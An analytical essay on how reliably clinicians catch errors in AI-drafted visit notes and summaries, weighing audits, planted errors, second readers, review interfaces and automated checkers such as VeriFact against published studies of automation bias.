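Doctors may still miss errors in AI drafts even if the law requires them to read the drafts. In *The limits of clinician vigilance as an AI safety bulwark* (*JAMA*, 2024), Adler-Milstein, Redelmeier and Wachter argued that human vigilance is an unreliable way to keep AI safe because people are prone to error. They also suggested design strategies to make vigilance more effective.

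AI-generated text may be particularly hard to review because checking it takes more mental effort than people have assumed, and reviewers tend to avoid that effort by relying on the software. *From authoring to editing* (Raka, Van Deusen and Wiberg, 2026) attributes this argument to Ohde and colleagues. Writing a note makes a doctor decide what mattered in the visit, but she can read a fluent draft without doing so. She therefore has to make those decisions deliberately before she can judge the draft.

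Later experiments support these arguments, though mostly with other tasks. In the MedStar simulation, physicians missed about two-thirds of the faulty replies. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026), 48 people, from final-year medical students to senior physicians, classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with an AI system's suggestions. The researchers told them that the system was 96 per cent accurate, then lowered its accuracy from 90 per cent in the first ten recordings to zero in the last ten. Participants' own accuracy fell from 81 to 58 per cent, which means that in the last ten recordings their answers matched the system's wrong suggestions about 42 per cent of the time. Only six people said afterwards, without prompting, that the system had become less reliable.

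In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a pilot study mostly of nurses, participants accepted half of the incorrect recommendations, even though they trusted them less on average than correct ones. But the paper also cites a study by Küper and colleagues in which 223 dermatologists relied little on AI advice.

None of these experiments tested visit notes. Raka and colleagues say that published studies of ambient scribes have measured time, workload and burnout, but not whether clinicians catch errors. If so, nobody has shown that any remedy reduces the share of errors that clinicians miss in visit notes, and hospitals have to judge the options by evidence from other tasks.

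### What a lower miss rate is worth

The UC Davis pilot gives a rough idea of what is at stake. Its physicians used a scribe for 7,545 notes and reported a serious error in 5.3 per cent of the drafts they rated:

7,545 notes × 5.3 per cent ≈ 400 faulty drafts

If the physicians failed to correct 10 per cent of those 400 drafts, they would sign about 40 notes with a serious error, and if they failed to correct 66 per cent, about 264. Both rates are illustrative, though the higher one resembles the MedStar result, which came from a different task. The true number of drafts with a serious error may also be higher than 400.

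One extra minute of checking per note would have taken the 31 physicians about 126 hours, or four hours each over the two months, and two extra minutes would have taken about 252 hours. If the two minutes cut the miss rate from 66 to 10 per cent, the physicians would have spent a little over an hour for each faulty note they kept out of the record. If the rate fell only to 56 per cent, they would have spent more than six hours for each one. A hospital can't tell whether the extra time is worthwhile unless it measures the miss rate before and after adding it.

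### How to audit signed notes

A hospital can estimate how many errors get through by checking a random sample of signed notes. Suppose it samples 300 and finds no serious error. If the true share of faulty notes is p, the chance that n notes contain none is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance at 5 per cent gives a shortcut called the rule of three:

upper limit on the error rate ≈ 3 ÷ number of notes checked

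For 300 notes, the upper limit on the rate of faulty notes is 1 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. The true rate is probably lower, but at just under 1 per cent, about 75 faulty notes would still have entered the record during the UC Davis pilot.

By the same rule, a doctor can learn little from her own experience with a tool. Health Populi's *Dr. Wachter Bets on A Giant Leap for AI in Health Care* (2026) quotes Robert Wachter, who co-wrote the *JAMA* article, on a question from the Stanford legal scholar Michelle Mello about whether it is fair to hold a physician liable when the AI was right the last 20 times and then went wrong. A run of 20 good drafts is compatible with an error in one draft in seven.

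An audit of 300 notes should easily distinguish between the two miss rates in the example. The auditor would expect to find one or two faulty notes if doctors miss 10 per cent of serious errors, and about ten if they miss 66 per cent. To estimate the miss rate directly, the auditor also needs the original drafts, to count the serious errors that doctors corrected.

This estimate would be rough, because 300 notes would include only about 16 faulty drafts. If doctors left the error in ten of them, the true miss rate could be from about 35 to 85 per cent.

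The auditor has to compare each note with the recording of the visit, or with a transcript that someone has checked against the recording. Comparing the note with the draft shows only what the doctor changed, and asking the doctor relies on the memory that may have failed her in the first place. (She is still the only person who can confirm an examination finding that she never said aloud.)

Auditors miss errors too. If they overlook a third of the faulty notes, finding no errors in a sample of 300 supports an upper limit of only about 1.5 per cent on the share of notes that are faulty. They would probably miss fewer omissions if they listened to the recording and listed what the note should contain before reading the note. At 20 minutes per recording, listening to 300 would take 100 hours, somewhat less than spending an extra minute on every note in the pilot.

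### Checking the riskiest items first

A doctor with one minute to review a draft should probably check the drugs, doses, diagnoses and follow-up, because errors there are most likely to change the patient's treatment. *Transforming Cardiology with AI* describes a scribe that recorded drugs perfectly in some notes and got them obviously wrong in others. The scribe once added "Advice: continue chemotherapy" to a cardiology draft after the patient mentioned having had cancer, an error that a cardiologist would have caught by reading only the advice.

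Other errors in these items look reasonable. *LLM-assisted medical documentation*, an ophthalmology study, gives the example of a six-month follow-up for a glaucoma patient who doesn't reliably stick to treatment and should come back in three months. To catch that error, the doctor has to recall or work out the right interval, not just judge whether six months sounds plausible.

A clinician could decide on the important items before opening the draft. The heart sound experiment tested a similar idea. Half the participants gave their own answer before seeing the AI's suggestion and could then change it. Overall, they did no better than those who saw the suggestion first, and on the last ten recordings they were right 52 per cent of the time, compared with 65 per cent for the other group. Their initial answers hadn't become significantly less accurate, so they had apparently abandoned correct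 answers after seeing the AI's suggestions.

The method may work better for visit notes, because a doctor usually knows whether she prescribed aspirin. A heart sound can be ambiguous, and a participant who doubted her own hearing had some reason to defer to a system she believed was 96 per cent accurate. But no one has measured how many more errors a doctor would catch in her notes with this method, and she might read the rest of the note less carefully.

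### Training and planted errors

Telling doctors about automation bias may not be enough to prevent it. AI-Rx, a healthcare newsletter, describes a trial in which 44 physicians with 20 hours of AI training worked through six diagnostic cases. Half received ChatGPT suggestions with deliberate errors in three of the cases. The newsletter concludes that training doesn't prevent automation bias, but the trial included no untrained physicians, who might have done worse. Preston and colleagues say research in several industries suggests that neither training nor accountability is a viable answer to over-reliance on automation.

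Training could instead give doctors practice at finding errors. Raka and colleagues propose that trainees complete a simulated visit and then correct an AI note containing planted errors, starting with obvious ones. Trainees would estimate how many errors they had caught and compare that with the true number. Raka and colleagues present this as a framework that still needs testing. It addresses a weakness in "trust but verify", since doctors normally get no sign when they miss an error.

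A hospital could also plant errors in drafts of real notes, which would measure the miss rate much faster than a random audit. If each of the 31 UC Davis physicians had reviewed drafts containing ten planted errors, the hospital would have had 310 errors to count. It would have needed to sample almost 6,000 drafts to find that many serious errors. Planted errors would also make faulty drafts more common, which might help doctors stay alert.

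An error planted in a real note to test a doctor could reach a patient. To prevent this, the software would have to hold the note after sign-off and remove any planted error the doctor missed before anyone else could read it. Simulated notes avoid that danger, but doctors know they are taking a test. In either case, the result depends on whether the planted errors resemble real ones, including omissions.

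### Alerts on unedited drafts

The EHR could warn a doctor who tries to sign an unedited draft. At UC Davis, physicians left about 15 per cent of notes unedited. If serious errors were equally common in edited and unedited drafts, the alert would appear for only about 60 of the 400 faulty drafts. It would not appear for the other 340 because the doctor would have made some edit, however minor. Most alerts would also concern sound drafts, so doctors would soon learn to dismiss them.

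*Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition* offers some support for general warnings. In its experiments, a message about AI error reduced how far people adopted a biased system's mistakes. However, the participants were non-experts doing a simulated medical task, and a message in an experiment is quite different from one a doctor sees several times a day. An alert about a specific sentence would probably be more useful, but the software would first have to find the error.

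### A second human reader

If two people checked every draft independently and each missed 66 per cent of the faulty ones, both would miss about 44 per cent. The number missed would fall from 264 to about 174. In practice it would probably fall less, because some errors are hard for everyone to catch. Fifteen of the 20 MedStar physicians, for example, failed to correct the reply about the child with ketoacidosis. A second reader of a visit note would also need the recording, because she wasn't in the room. The doctor might read less carefully because someone else was checking.

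Some indirect evidence suggests that a second reader would notice different things from the first. In *VeriFact* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2025), three clinicians compared each statement in a set of hospital summaries with the patient's record. Where at least one clinician judged that the record didn't support a statement, the clinicians agreed only 31 to 34 per cent of the time, roughly what a two-to-one split produces. A second reader would therefore raise many doubts the first hadn't, but some would be mistaken, and someone would have to decide which.

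Having two people read every note would use up much of the time that the scribe saves a hospital. A second reader is easier to justify for a small number of high-risk texts, such as discharge instructions for patients with complicated drug regimens.

### Interfaces designed for review

Source links save a reviewer much of the searching, and a better layout might save more. Zhang, Yu and colleagues built a page that places each section of a draft report beside a chart of the patient's readings (*Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence*, 2026). A doctor who reads in the draft that blood pressure has risen can see the measurements without opening another screen.

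Three physicians reviewed 24 reports this way. They estimated that they changed 8.3 per cent of the content, and the only safety concern they raised was minor. But they rated the time saved at 4.79 on a scale where 5 meant no different from writing the report themselves. Writing a report typically took them at least 15 minutes. Zhang and colleagues call this an "accountability paradox" because the physicians felt responsible for checking everything even though the drafts were good.

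From a safety point of view, a doctor who checks everything is doing what the hospital asked. The pilot can't show whether the layout helped the doctors find errors, because the researchers planted none and relied on the doctors to report problems.

Making editing easier can also introduce errors. Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues (2025), in *Editing with AI*, asked nine ophthalmologists to answer 144 questions about cataract surgery. They wrote some answers from scratch, edited some AI drafts directly, and revised others by giving the model instructions. Giving instructions took less effort than direct editing, but it was less precise and introduced errors. After an AI revision, the doctor has to check the whole draft again, including the parts she had already approved.

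### Automated checks against the record

VeriFact, which Chung and colleagues developed at Stanford, uses AI to check a text against the patient's record. It splits the text into statements and searches the record for the passages most relevant to each one. A language model then labels each statement as supported, not supported or not addressed, and gives a reason.

In one example, an AI summary stated that a patient had been put on a ventilator because of worsening septic shock. VeriFact retrieved nursing notes recording that the ventilator was for a procedure, and marked the statement as unsupported. Of the summary's 30 statements, VeriFact marked two as unsupported and one as not addressed, so a doctor with little time could start with those three.

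Chung and colleagues tested VeriFact on 13,290 statements from summaries of 100 patients' hospital stays. For the AI-written summaries, its labels agreed with the clinicians' final verdict up to 92.7 per cent of the time, while the highest agreement between individual clinicians was 88.5 per cent. The researchers suggest that VeriFact is better at checking these statements than the average clinician, but the comparison is not quite fair because the final verdict was a majority vote, with further review where all three clinicians disagreed. A vote evens out individual mistakes, so a single clinician would probably also agree with it more often than with one colleague.

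High overall agreement is also a poor measure of how many errors VeriFact catches. If 90 per cent of statements were supported, a program that labelled every statement as supported would agree with the clinicians 90 per cent of the time and find no errors. VeriFact does better than that, but a hospital would need to know what share of the false statements it flags. VeriFact runs on Llama 3.1, an open language model from 2024, and newer models may improve the results.

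VeriFact has two limits that a better model wouldn't remove. It checks only what the text contains, so it can't find omissions, and it treats the record as true. *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop* (2026) shows why the second limit matters. The study added synthetic AI-generated content to old hospital records, including tentative diagnoses that the patient's record didn't support. Language models then carried those diagnoses into new summaries, and standard quality measures didn't detect the problem. A checker that relied on the same records could find a source for each diagnosis.

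The record can't confirm much of a visit note, because much of what a patient says is new. The software would have to check the note against the transcript instead. Even for a summary, the hospital should run VeriFact before the doctor edits the draft. Chung and colleagues expect VeriFact to be less accurate if she adds things she knows from talking to the patient, because it may mark them as unsupported.

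Chen and colleagues built a checker for draft replies that gives a language model up to five earlier replies to similar messages, so that it can judge a draft by how the clinic usually responds. A physician reviewed 100 drafts, and the checker found 58 per cent of the specific errors the physician identified. The physician had found only 44 per cent of the errors the checker reported, so a doctor using it would see more false alarms than real errors. It might perform worse in daily use, because the test sample contained an unusually large share of drafts that the checker had flagged.

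Suppose a similar tool flagged 60 per cent of the 400 faulty visit notes, and physicians corrected every one it flagged. If they still missed 66 per cent of the remaining 160, about 106 faulty notes would get through. If they stopped reading notes the tool hadn't flagged, all 160 would get through. Without the tool, physicians would miss 264 faulty notes at a 66 per cent miss rate, but only 40 at a 10 per cent miss rate. An automated check could therefore let more faulty notes through at a hospital whose doctors review well, even if it reduced the number where doctors review poorly.

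### Who has to act

| Remedy | Who has to act | Nearest evidence | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk items first | Clinician, with time and a list from the institution | Examples of harmful errors in real drafts | Whether doctors catch more errors |
| Planted errors | Institution, with the vendor's help for real notes | A proposal by Raka and colleagues | Whether practice improves everyday review |
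| Alerts on unedited drafts | Vendor and institution | Warnings given to non-experts | Whether doctors keep reading the alerts |
| Second reader | Institution | Disagreement among the clinicians in Chung and colleagues' study | How many extra errors the reader finds |
| Interface for review | Vendor | A pilot with three physicians by Zhang and colleagues | Whether doctors miss fewer errors |
| Automated check | Vendor, with local testing by the institution | Tests on summaries and draft replies | Whether doctors still read unflagged text |

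The only one of these things the clinician can do alone is read the drug list first. She can't lengthen her appointments, keep a recording that the vendor deletes or put the transcript beside the draft. She can still report the errors she finds and refuse to sign a note she hasn't had time to read.

Hospitals should decide exactly what they expect a clinician's check to cover. The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026) describes a proposal by Price that hospitals and regulators give clinicians clear and limited roles in overseeing AI, supported by training and monitoring. A hospital could make the doctor responsible for confirming the drugs, diagnoses and plan in each note, and use audits to find out how often the rest is wrong. This would be more honest than asking for a full check that the doctor has no time to do, but the hospital would have to accept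 that some errors in the rest of the note would get through.

Vendors can reduce the number of errors that reviewers have to catch. *Recommendations for Clinicians, Technologists, and Healthcare Organizations*, a 2024 position statement from the Society of General Internal Medicine, objects to the expectation that physicians will simply supervise generative AI. It compares physicians to pilots, who shouldn't have to question their GPS when planning a flight. Drafts are far from that reliable when one in 19 contains a serious error, but the statement is right that better drafts would help even doctors who review badly.

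### When a doctor should write the text herself

AI drafting saves a doctor time only if:

time to read, check and correct the draft < time to write the text

In *Clinician Experiences With Ambient Scribe Technology to Assist With Documentation Burden*, some clinicians reported that editing and proofreading sometimes offset the time the tool had saved them. Checking AI-drafted replies to patients is also likely to offset the time saved when the replies are short.

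Checking a discharge summary thoroughly can take longer than writing one. The clinicians in the VeriFact study spent 1,618 hours labelling statements, about 2.4 minutes per statement for each clinician. At that rate, checking a summary with 30 statements would take more than an hour, whereas writing one can take 15 to 30 minutes. The comparison exaggerates the problem, because the clinicians were labelling unfamiliar patients' records for research, and nobody verifies a doctor's own summary that carefully. But it suggests that a doctor who approves a long AI summary in two minutes has checked only a small part of it.

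Doctors also have good reason to write a visit note themselves if the vendor keeps no recording or transcript to check a draft against. Raka and colleagues list situations where scribes tend to perform poorly, including visits with several speakers, visits in a language other than English, and urgent or unusual cases. *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine* reports that AI-assisted notes were also of lower quality for children in the emergency department study by Morey and colleagues.

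Preston and colleagues suggest that clinicians could keep writing the most important judgements themselves, or use software that helps them organise and recall information without producing a full note. For example, Mr Hale's doctor could write her own plan, and the software could then list anything in the transcript that she hadn't mentioned, such as the statin he had stopped. She would check a short list of possible omissions instead of searching a finished note for them. The software would still have to detect that the statin was missing, and AI judges have so far been poor at detecting omissions.

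Price also looks ahead to medical AI that works without constant review by clinicians, and encourages regulators to test such systems as independent tools. Using AI this way would remove the work of checking, but a scribe would have to be much more accurate to pass such a test.
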